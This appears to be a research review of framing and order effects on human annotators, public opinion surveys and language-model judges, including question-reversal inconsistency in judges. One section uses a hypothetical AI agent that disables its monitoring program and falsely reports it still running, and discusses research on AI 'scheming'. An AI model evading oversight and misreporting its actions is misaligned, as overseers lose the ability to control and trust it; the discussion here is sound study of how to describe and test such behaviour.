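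The order should matter more when the items are stronger and the annotator is more sensitive to them. The gap between the two final opinions is α × β × the strength of the favorable item × the strength of the unfavorable item, ignoring the minus sign. In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the annotator's starting opinion. If both items had a strength of only 0.2, the gap would be 0.04. If the items kept their original strength but the annotator were half as sensitive to each, it would be 0.09.

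If both items are favorable, or both unfavorable, the formula gives the same final opinion in either order. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, list this as a prediction of the model, along with strong recency for mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that found recency with conflicting evidence, and stronger recency when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Recency persisted even after training meant to help participants understand the task, so telling annotators about order effects may not be enough to prevent them.

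People may also give bad news more weight than good news. In *Dwelling on the bad*, Burns, Pothos and White found that negative arguments had more influence than positive ones, whether or not the task was cumulative. If the missing warning had a strength of −0.8 in the example, the final opinions would be 0.16 with the favorable item first and 0.64 with it last. The average of the two orders would drop from 0.50 to 0.40. Using both orders equally often would cancel the order effect, but the average would still include the extra weight on harm.

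### Why the timing of the verdict matters

The calculation above assumes that people update after each item, and asking for a rating each time makes them do so. In Hogarth and Einhorn's account, people who give only one verdict at the end can start from the first information and pay less attention to the rest. Suppose an annotator gives the second item half its normal strength and then adjusts once. If the favorable item comes first, the combined evidence is 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, and the opinion becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. If the unfavorable item comes first, the opinion becomes 0.35. The first item now has more influence on the opinion, which is a primacy effect.

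The model includes an exception for complicated material. People who can't keep everything in mind may update their judgment as they read, even if nobody asks for a verdict until the end, and this again produces recency. That might explain why the women in the tamoxifen trial favored the drug more when its benefits came last, if the decision aid was too complex to take in as a whole. But exceptions like this make the model harder to refute. A researcher who finds recency where the model predicts primacy can always suggest that the material was complicated, unless someone measured its complexity beforehand.

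Another explanation for recency, from *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, is that people give too little weight to what they already believe. Participants saw sequences of colored beads and judged which hidden box the beads came from. Someone who follows Bayes' rule can add up the evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favor, so the order makes no difference. But suppose a person starts undecided and keeps only 80% of the earlier log-odds at each step. A favorable item of +1 followed by an unfavorable item of −1 leaves 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, a probability of about 45%. The reverse order leaves +0.2, or about 55%. This explanation doesn't require any contrast between good and bad news.

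Experienced people may also interpret the same fact differently depending on what they already know. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* reports on simulator studies with Patriot air defense officers. The results support the hypothesis that primacy occurs when people can explain away the latest information, and recency when they can't. An annotator who already likes the acetaminophen answer might decide that the warning on the packet is enough. A wrong dose would be harder to dismiss. The type of harm could then matter as much as when the annotator gives a verdict.

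Earlier evidence might also affect judgments of later outputs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research in which people who evaluated a sequence of evidence gave disproportionate weight to the latest outcome, and suggests that repeated work with an AI system could have the same effect. An annotator who has just seen a chatbot make a dangerous mistake might therefore judge its next answer more harshly, regardless of question order.

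### Are framing effects mistakes?

A framing effect is an error only if the two descriptions give people the same information. Logically equivalent descriptions can give different information, because listeners can also learn from which one the speaker chose. McKenzie and Nelson made this argument in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals* (2003), and Sher and McKenzie developed it in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). Their standard example is a cup filled to the middle. People are more likely to call it "half full" if it was empty before and "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that the cup was probably full before.

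Similarly, an annotator asked "Is this answer unsafe?" might suspect that a user or a filter has flagged the answer, because people seldom ask that about one that looks fine. Order can also carry information, since a reviewer who puts the missing warning first may be signaling that it matters most. On the information-leakage account, responding to such signals is sensible, and the effect should depend on what people believe about whoever chose the words.

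An experiment by Barnett and colleagues supports a related idea about the choice of evidence. Two contestants could see five sticks, each one to nine inches long, and each contestant chose one to show to a judge. One contestant earned money if the judge decided the sticks' average length was above five inches, and the other if the judge decided it was below. The 723 participants first predicted which stick a contestant would show and later acted as the judge.

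Weak evidence was the most revealing case. Taken literally, a six-inch stick slightly supports the contestant arguing for "longer". But participants who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence gave an average rating of 34.7 out of 100, where 50 was neutral and higher ratings favored the contestant. They apparently reasoned that a contestant with a longer stick would have shown it. The other participants gave an average of 50.1. By the same logic, a note that praises an AI answer only for its neat formatting could make an annotator think worse of the answer.

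The two groups differed in expectations they already had, not ones the researchers assigned, so they may have differed in other ways too. Participants who then saw an equally strong stick from the opposing side also gave more weight to the second stick. In the same task, people may therefore both make sensible inferences about the source and overweight the latest evidence.

A similar argument could excuse the students in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" could likewise mean at least 400. On that reading, the first program is better than the second, and preferring it isn't inconsistent. Many earlier studies found that the framing effect usually disappeared when researchers described both options completely, which seemed to support this explanation.

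A larger experiment has challenged those findings. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, analyzed data from 1,697 US adults, who each made four choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some saw the standard, incomplete descriptions, while others saw complete ones. In the disease problem, the complete descriptions gave both how many people would be saved and how many would not, or how many would die and how many would not.

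| Descriptions | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, incomplete | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

Complete descriptions removed more than half of the effect, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant (P < .001). DeKay also randomized which option came first and found the effect in both orders. The earlier studies typically had fewer than 100 participants with complete descriptions, compared with 477 in DeKay's study, so they could easily have missed a difference of this size.

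DeKay found that a model based on the strength of the words could explain what remained. It scores a good outcome as +1 and "no people will be saved" as −1, but "400 people will not be saved" as only −0.23, because the negation sounds milder. The certain option therefore averages +0.39 in the complete gain wording and −0.39 in the complete loss wording, although the facts are the same. DeKay added this model only after seeing that others couldn't explain the results, and estimated its key number from the data. But the model also outperformed most of its rivals on data from an earlier experiment, which makes it more credible.

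The experiment is evidence that missing information doesn't explain the whole effect. It doesn't rule out information leakage, because someone still had to choose between "saved" and "die", and participants might have inferred something from that choice. In a stronger test, researchers would tell some participants that a coin toss had determined the wording. If the effect came entirely from inferences about the speaker, it should disappear for those participants.

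An annotator may reasonably infer from a question's wording why it was asked, but this can make the label less useful. Developers want to know what the annotator thinks of the output, and a label based partly on that inference partly reflects the developer's own suspicion. The risk is greatest when the wording varies between outputs. If every output gets the same question, the wording can't single out any one of them, but it can still suggest how strict the developer wants annotators to be.

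## Does the description of an AI system change how people judge it?

Descriptions of AI can change how people judge it, but the largest changes come from descriptions that also give people different information. Communication researchers call it emphasis framing when one message stresses a technology's benefits and another stresses its risks. These messages differ in content, unlike the two versions of the disease problem. In stricter tests, researchers change only a label, such as "AI" or "algorithm", or express the same accuracy figure in two ways.

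### Messages about benefits or dangers

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested very short messages in a national survey of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read that some people say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third read both sentences in random order, and a control group read neither. Participants then gave their views on developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

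| Message | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Benefits | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Dangers | 2.41 |

The benefits and dangers groups differed significantly from each other, by 0.18 points (0.17 standard deviations). Neither differed significantly from the control group or from the people who read both sentences.

The researchers also showed some participants pictures of virtual assistants (such as Alexa and Siri), friendly robots or menacing film robots. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but their effect depended on which sentences people read. Among the 16 groups of about 120 people each, support was highest (2.70) in the group that read about benefits and saw virtual assistants, and lowest (2.22) in the group that read about dangers and saw menacing film robots. Chance probably exaggerates this gap because it compares the two most extreme groups.

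Longer messages had a larger effect in a May 2024 survey experiment with about 3,000 US adults. One group read a mock news article about the benefits of AI for work, health, safety and education, and another read one about its risks in the same areas. Each article was just over 400 words long. A control group read only a definition. The table shows the changes relative to the control group, on scales from 1 to 7.

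| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on jobs, health care and other areas be positive? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

The published changes in support for developing AI are identical to those in the second row, which may be a copying error.

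Readers of the two articles differed by 0.91 points, or 15% of the scale's length, when rating whether benefits outweigh risks. Bingaman's single sentences produced a difference of 4.5%, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed and ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Compared with the control group, the article about risks shifted opinions two to three times as much as the article about benefits. Efendic and colleagues likewise found that texts about risk had more influence than texts about benefits.

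The comparison between the two articles is more reliable than the comparison with the control group. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. This left 829 and 877 readers, compared with 1,330 people in the control group. If impatient readers hold different views about AI, the article groups no longer match the control group.

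The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three more experiments, with 7,867 US adults in 2022 and 2023. The institute, which advises nonprofits on communication, tested 32 messages against control groups that read nothing. It randomized the order of the questions to prevent order effects. Most messages explained how AI can be biased or cause harm, so the experiments don't compare benefits with risks.

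A message describing AI as echoing society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75% relative to the control group, which was not statistically significant. A version describing AI as echoing the interests of powerful people raised agreement by 6.5%, which was statistically significant. The institute's graphs show changes of about 2% to 7%, but they include only results that support its recommendations. With 32 messages and several outcomes for each, chance alone should produce some significant results. Also, people who agree that biased AI causes harm right after reading that it does may have learned something, or may simply be repeating the message.

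All of these experiments asked about AI in general, and such messages would probably matter less to an annotator judging a particular answer.

### "AI", "algorithm" or "computer program"

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) changed only the name of the system. In their first study, 397 people, mostly from the United Kingdom, each answered questions about one of ten terms. They rated "artificial intelligence" 2.39 out of 5 on average for human-like qualities such as having intentions, compared with 1.97 for "algorithm" and 1.76 for "computer program". But the term had no significant effect on how well people thought the system would perform 13 tasks compared with a human. The researchers suggest that comparing the system with a human made people treat every term as "not a human".

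The second study's task was closer to judging an AI system's conduct. Each of the 622 participants read about a decision affecting an employee called Chris. In one story, the system assigned Chris to check a machine part, and in the other it evaluated Chris's performance from recorded customer calls. They rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

| Who or what decided | Fairness of evaluation | Trust in evaluation | Fairness of assignment | Trust in assignment |
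|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |

When the system evaluated Chris, people rated it significantly fairer and more trustworthy if it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than if it was called "artificial intelligence". Calling it a "computer program" made no significant difference. The advantage of "sophisticated statistical model", about a point, disappeared when the system only assigned work. The term had no effect on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just. The task mattered more than the term, with "artificial intelligence" rated 2.6 points fairer for assigning work than for evaluating it.

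These differences could still affect whether a study replicates. An earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager who assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but people trusted it significantly less than the manager when it was called "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm" or either of two other terms. Each group had only about 45 people, so some of the differences between terms could be due to chance.

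Even switching between the labels "AI system" and "statistical model" may not produce a pure framing effect, because "statistical model" is more specific. A reader might reasonably infer from it that the system relies on data and follows a consistent method.

Pew Research Center made a similar change of label between surveys. In November 2021, it asked how people felt about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in daily life, and 37% were more concerned than excited. In December 2022, it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" instead, and the figure was 38%. This fits the small difference between the two terms in Langer's experiment, although opinions might also have changed over the year. By the summer of 2023, the figure had risen to 52%, though the wording stayed the same.

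### Success rates and error rates

Accuracy figures allow a purer test of framing, because "right 95% of the time" and "wrong 5% of the time" describe the same record. Langer and colleagues suggest that telling people a system was accurate in 95% of cases might weaken the effect of its label, since people would no longer have to guess how well it works. They didn't test this, or whether people judge a system differently when given its error rate instead of its success rate.

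The disease problem gives some reason to expect that a system would look worse when described by its error rate than by its accuracy rate. DeKay's experiment suggests that giving both figures would reduce this effect but not remove it. However, those participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, which is different from rating the quality of one system.

Reporting failure rates instead of success rates can also change how large a difference looks. Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 96.34% of the time, a difference of less than two percentage points. Their failure rates are 5.33% and 3.66%, so Claude Fable 5.1, the newer model, failed 46% more often. Both comparisons are correct, but they could give readers very different impressions of the newer model.

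### Two polls that seem to disagree

In March and April 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked people in 30 countries whether they agreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In the United States, 42% agreed and 41% disagreed. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Half were "more concerned than excited", 10% were "more excited than concerned", and 38% were equally concerned and excited. A year later, the shares were almost the same, at 52%, 9% and 37% (Pew Research Center, 2026).

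Americans look evenly divided in one poll, but in the other, people who are concerned outnumber those who are excited by five to one. The wording is an obvious possible explanation for the gap, but the polls differed in several ways.

| | Ipsos | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Products and services that use AI | Growing use of AI in daily life |
| Type of judgment | Benefits against drawbacks | Excitement against concern |
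| Answers | Agree or disagree with a favorable statement | Either feeling, or both equally |
| People | Online adults under 75 | Adults of all ages, mostly online, some by phone |

People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have made views of AI look more favorable in the Ipsos poll, where agreeing counted as a favorable answer. Recruitment also differed, since Pew Research Center draws its panel from a random sample of home addresses, which includes people who don't normally go online.

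Differences between the samples can't be the whole explanation, because the balance of opinion also differed between questions within the same Ipsos sample. US respondents were evenly split on benefits and drawbacks, but 64% agreed that AI products and services made them nervous and 38% agreed that they made them excited. People can reasonably be nervous about something they think is useful overall.

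The contrast between feelings and benefits isn't a full explanation either. Pew asked respondents to rate AI's benefits and risks for society, in random order, rather than their feelings about it, and more than twice as many rated the risks high as rated the benefits high. However, Pew's questions were about society, whereas the Ipsos statement was about products and services.

In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven reports on a later poll that used the same statement as the Ipsos poll. In October 2025, 50% of 500 US adults agreed with it and 20% disagreed. Disagreement was about half as common as in the Ipsos poll, a gap much too large to be explained by the usual sampling error of about four points. Since the statement was the same, the difference must come from something else, such as the sample, the date, the answer options or the earlier questions.

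Second Raven also had an AI interviewer ask people what they had been thinking about. Among those who mentioned only effects on individuals, 62% agreed that AI had more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of respondents who considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. This difference might explain why questions about products get more favorable answers than questions about society. But people chose what to think about and described it afterwards, so those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention job losses or surveillance.

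A better test would give each question to a random half of the same sample. A Pew Research Center (2024) survey asked the same people about their excitement and concern about AI, and later whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally. This kept the sample and date constant, but everyone answered the question about feelings first, so an order effect could have influenced answers to the later question.

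### "Scheming" and "deceived"

Suppose an AI agent switches off a monitoring program and then reports that the program is still running. One description might give only those two facts, while another might state that the agent deceived its operator. The second adds a claim about the agent's intent, because a false report could also be a mistake.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticize research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want from a system. They compare this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some researchers treated striking anecdotes as evidence of language, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that much of its signing followed prompts from its teachers. Summerfield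 and colleagues argue that research on scheming also relies on anecdotes, lacks clear theory and too readily attributes human traits to models. If they are right, calling a model's behavior "scheming" can assume what an experiment was supposed to establish.

The best defense of intentional language is that it helps people predict behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win than by trying to trace its code, whether or not the program has feelings about winning.

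The same argument applies to the agent that switched off its monitor. If it gave a false report to avoid oversight, it should be less likely to do so when monitoring wouldn't interfere with its task. If it misread a log file, it should make the same mistake whether or not monitoring would interfere, and correct its report when someone points to the right line. If tests support the first explanation, a "neutral" description would leave out something important. But the reply justifies the word "deceived" only when someone has done such tests, and Summerfield and colleagues also want better-controlled experiments.

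Langer's results offer only indirect evidence on whether these words make people blame an AI system more or see it as more dangerous. They don't suggest a simple link between human-like qualities and harsh judgments. People saw a "computer program" as much less human-like than "artificial intelligence", but thought it was almost equally unfair for either to evaluate Chris.

Two German experiments suggest that the effect of describing an AI as human-like or machine-like depends on the setting. Among 862 people who read a news-style article about AI, machine-like wording increased trust. Among 868 people who talked to a chatbot, human-like cues indirectly improved evaluations by strengthening the sense of social connection. Both experiments concern trust, however, and someone might distrust a system without blaming it.

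A direct test would show people the same record of the agent's actions and vary only whether the summary used "deceived" or "reported incorrectly". Participants would rate how dangerous the agent was and how much they blamed it and its developer. Some participants should also see evidence about why the agent gave the false report. If the word still affected these participants' ratings, its effect would not be due only to what it told them about the agent's purpose.

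## Does a model judge contradict itself when the question is reversed?

Model judges contradict themselves, but how often varies greatly by model. In the main experiment on this question, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gave incompatible answers to a question and its reverse about 6% of the time on average, while two small open models did so more than half the time. Contradictions help researchers find errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If a judge labels a comment toxic in one answer and non-toxic in the other, one of the answers must be wrong.

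### Asking each question both ways

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models as judges on four tasks. Each model judged every item twice, once with a question about some property and once with a question about its absence.

| Task | Items | Question | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is the answer not truthful? |
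| Jailbreak detection | 300 | Did the response provide concrete guidance toward a prohibited goal? | Did the response avoid such guidance? |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is the text non-toxic? |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is the text grammatically incorrect? |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI system to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In the jailbreak task, the judge saw the prohibited goal, the prompt and the AI's response. This is the only one of the four tasks that involves judging AI outputs, and it has just 300 of the 3,300 items. The truthfulness task uses answers that people wrote for a test of common misconceptions, and the other two use online comments and example sentences.

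Each question had its own prompt, so question order could not affect the answers. The judge had to think step by step, give a one-sentence reason and end with "yes" or "no". Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the researchers set it to zero for the models that allowed it.

Two numbers summarize the results. The inconsistency rate is the share of items on which the judge answers "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. The acquiescence score is the share of all answers that are "yes", minus 50%. A judge that never contradicts itself scores zero, because every item gets one "yes" and one "no". Suppose a judge reads 100 comments:

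| "Is it toxic?" | "Is it non-toxic?" | Number of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 46 |
| No | Yes | 44 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 |
| No | No | 8 |

The last two rows are contradictions, so the inconsistency rate is 10%. The judge answered "yes" 94 times out of 200 (47%), so its acquiescence score is −3 points, a lean toward "no". The score always equals half the difference between the two kinds of contradiction, here (2 − 8) / 2. A judge with 30 contradictions of each kind would score zero while contradicting itself on 60% of the comments.

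### How often the judges contradicted themselves

None of the 14 judges was fully consistent. The table gives inconsistency rates for eight of them, including Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen models. Labels such as 70B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Acquiescence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
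| GPT-5-mini | 6.10% | 6.67% | 3.20% | 6.80% | 5.69% | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.60% | 10.67% | 2.10% | 4.70% | 5.77% | −1.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.30% | 11.00% | 4.80% | 2.90% | 7.00% | +2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 8.50% | 10.24% | 5.50% | 6.20% | 7.61% | −0.57 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 15.50% | 5.46% | 3.20% | 7.40% | 7.89% | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.80% | 12.67% | 70.90% | 4.30% | 26.42% | −3.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.70% | 63.00% | 44.94% | 45.40% | 59.51% | −18.22 |
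| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 59.36% | 80.08% | 34.18% | 91.55% | 66.29% | +0.19 |

Larger models generally contradicted themselves less often, but there were odd exceptions. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items but only 4% of the grammar items, so its problem seems specific to the pair of toxicity questions.

GPT-5-mini had the lowest average, but its lead over GPT-5 means little because the average gives the 300 jailbreak items as much weight as each set of 1,000. If every item counts equally, GPT-5 has the lower rate, about 4.7% compared with 5.5% for GPT-5-mini.

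GPT-5 did worst on jailbreaks, the task closest to safety testing, where it contradicted itself on 32 of 300 items. An attack success rate based on its verdicts could therefore depend on which question the evaluator asked. On average, the four OpenAI judges contradicted themselves on 9.8% of jailbreak items, compared with 3.6% of toxic comments.

All four LLaMA models leaned toward "yes" and all four OpenAI models toward "no", while the six Qwen models split evenly. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the lean is intrinsic to each model family. But the leans are small, at most 2.4 points for LLaMA and 1.4 for OpenAI, and LLaMA 3.2 1B's is indistinguishable from zero. Answers also varied by task. After adjustment for each model's overall lean, questions about grammar and toxicity drew more "yes" answers, and questions about jailbreaks and truthfulness drew more "no" answers.

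Even when a judge leans only slightly toward one answer, most of its contradictions can be in that direction. GPT-5's figures imply that it answered "no" to both questions on about 124 items and "yes" to both on about 32.

### Chance, misread negation or a habit of saying "no"?

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the contradictions might be due to chance. To check, Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts. Its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items, compared with 5.69% when the question changed. Chance therefore explains only a small part of that model's contradictions.

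The balance between the two kinds of contradiction is another way to check whether they arise by chance. Suppose a judge calls a borderline comment toxic with probability *q*, and the wording makes no difference. It then says "yes" to "Is it toxic?" with probability *q* and "yes" to "Is it non-toxic?" with probability 1 − *q*. Two "yes" answers have a probability of *q*(1 − *q*), and so do two "no" answers. Chance should therefore produce roughly equal numbers of each, but GPT-5 gave two "no" answers about four times as often as two "yes" answers. Chance alone also shouldn't push the inconsistency rate above 50%. LLaMA 3.2 1B had a rate of 92% on grammar, so it must usually have given the same answer to both questions.

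Chance matters more when the verdict is close. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two AI answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on that question. At temperature zero, which is closer to Hwang's setup, this rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

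A flip rate understates how often two runs disagree, because either run can be the one that flips. Flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% mean that two runs could disagree up to about 5% and 15% of the time, respectively, which is in the same range as the inconsistency rates of Hwang's better judges. However, Yagubyan deliberately used pairs of almost equally good answers and shuffled their order between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the flips. Chance could still account for a fair share of the contradictions in the 13 judges without a repeat-run baseline.

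Misreading negation would produce a different pattern, because a judge that missed the "non-" in "non-toxic" would answer "yes" twice for toxic comments and "no" twice for harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, it would contradict itself constantly but show almost no lean toward either answer, much like LLaMA 3.2 1B. A judge that tends to answer "no" would do so for both kinds of comment. Qwen 2.5 3B seems to fit this pattern, since its figures imply two "no" answers on nearly half of all items. Hwang and colleagues saw the same tendency when they read its answers. Splitting the other judges' contradictions by the correct label would help distinguish between these explanations.

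Misreading the questions is a poor explanation for GPT-5's contradictions in the examples that Hwang and colleagues print. In one, the prohibited goal was a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 said that the AI's response provided concrete guidance, because it outlined specific design elements, and also that it avoided concrete guidance, because the description was generic. Each reason fits its question, so GPT-5 apparently understood both questions, but the reasons contradict each other. In another example, about stealing from a charity, GPT-5 answered "no" to both questions, first because the response was too vague and then because it described a specific tactic.

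Two "no" answers are sometimes defensible. A judge might set a high bar for saying "yes" and so reject both claims about a borderline response. Some reversed questions also aren't exact opposites of the originals. A comment that is rude but not quite toxic may not deserve the label "non-toxic" either. Two "yes" answers, as for the video game, are harder to defend.

### Other changes to a judge's instructions

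Evaluators often rewrite a judge's instructions, though they seldom ask a question and its exact reverse. Yagubyan compared two prompt templates meant to be equivalent. One told the model it was an impartial judge, while the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and added step-by-step instructions. Two model judges answered each of ten questions 20 times with each template, and the majority verdict changed between templates in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs.

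Yagubyan estimates that the majority verdict from 20 runs is wrong about 3% of the time, so chance alone would probably change about 5% of verdicts. The templates therefore seem to have had a real effect, but the sample is tiny. The second template also added instructions, so the result doesn't show that synonyms alone can reverse a quarter of verdicts.

A judge can also fail to change its verdict when the meaning of its instructions changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on Gemma and LLaMA responses to 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for testing AI systems. The researchers kept each response fixed and reversed the grading criterion, so a judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict. The judge they tested reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of the Gemma responses and 32.2% of the LLaMA responses.

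These results concern AI outputs directly, and they are far worse than those of Hwang's better judges. The reversed criteria may partly explain this, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and the researchers only partly checked them by hand. But if most of the criteria were sound, the judge must often have graded the response on a general impression rather than on the criterion. Such a judge might give the acetaminophen answer the same verdict whether the criterion rewarded a liver warning or penalized one.

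The sample verdicts an evaluator puts in a prompt can also make a judge lean toward "yes". In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge accepted more items from two video question-answering datasets when more of the sample verdicts were "yes" (correlations of 0.76 and 0.79), though these correlations come from only a few sets of samples. In a separate test with a single sample verdict, acceptance on one dataset was about five points higher when that verdict was "yes" than when it was "no". Sample verdicts can't explain the leans in Hwang's experiment, because its prompts contained none.

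### "Yes" and "no" in moral dilemmas

Research on moral dilemmas has compared models with people, although the models gave advice or opinions instead of judging AI outputs. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to language models and to people, with 474 participants in one study and 491 in another. Most of the models were biased toward answering "no", so their advice could flip when a rewording changed which choice "no" stood for. People did not show this bias. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that wording did affect people, but that the models were far more sensitive to it.

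Cheung and colleagues traced the lean to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of LLaMA 3.1 had the lean, but neither the version without that training nor Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did. This is good evidence for one model family, but the LLaMA 3.1 judges in Hwang's experiment leaned slightly toward "yes", which suggests that a family's lean can change with the task.

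Other work also finds that the direction varies. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favored "yes" and others strongly favored "no". It also cites a 2025 study by Braun in which models answered 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts. In English, the models leaned toward "no", the opposite of the acquiescence that survey researchers see in people.

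The newest judges in Hwang's experiment date from August 2025. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested later models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on 20 moral dilemmas. Huang ran 1.35 million trials across ten models in 23 configurations, varying whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. This design separates three preferences that simply reversing the question doesn't distinguish: for a particular word, for a position in the list, and for agreeing with whatever the question proposes.

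Huang reports each preference on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had the largest overall preference when it answered without reasoning, at 0.91 toward "no". The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this, and its position as the second option accounted for 0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna's overall preference on the same measure was 0.08, which was indistinguishable from zero. But when the answers had neutral labels, it favored the affirmative one by 0.42. An evaluator who only reversed yes-or-no questions would have missed this preference.

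Extended reasoning usually made the pulls smaller. It reduced the overall pull by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.28 for Claude Opus 5, which had only small pulls of any kind at its maximum reasoning setting. GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for the affirmative answer fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning setting rose, but didn't disappear. Every configuration had at least one pull distinguishable from zero. Huang measured several pulls for each configuration and didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so a few of the small ones are probably due to chance.

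The pulls were strongest on dilemmas where a model had no clear preference, and vanished where it had one. If judges behave the same way, they should contradict themselves mostly on borderline outputs. No published study appears to have reversed the question for judges released in 2026, so it's unclear whether Huang's results carry over to judging.

Relabeling the options can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

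### Questions that suggest an answer

A question can also hint at the answer the asker expects. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat. Asking "Willow is the better choice, right?" instead of "Is Willow the better choice?" lowered agreement by 32 points for Claude Fable 5 and 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. The oldest models in most families agreed at least as often with the "right?" wording as with the neutral question. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points on average.

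The apparent effect of adding "right?" to a question depended on which wording was treated as neutral. Of the 106 models, 81 agreed significantly less with the "right?" version than with "Should I go with Willow?", and none agreed more. When every version named both cats, 14 agreed less with the "right?" version and 12 agreed more. A single "neutral" wording is therefore also an unreliable baseline for measuring bias in a judge.

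Two other experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could see which wording caused errors. In Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), *More or Less Wrong*, six models compared quantities in 300 pairs of arithmetic problems, such as the hours two people spent cleaning, and answered "more", "less" or "equal". The error rate for each answer was how often a model gave it when it was wrong. For "equal", this rate was low with neutral wording but reached 94% for one model when the prompt mentioned "equal".

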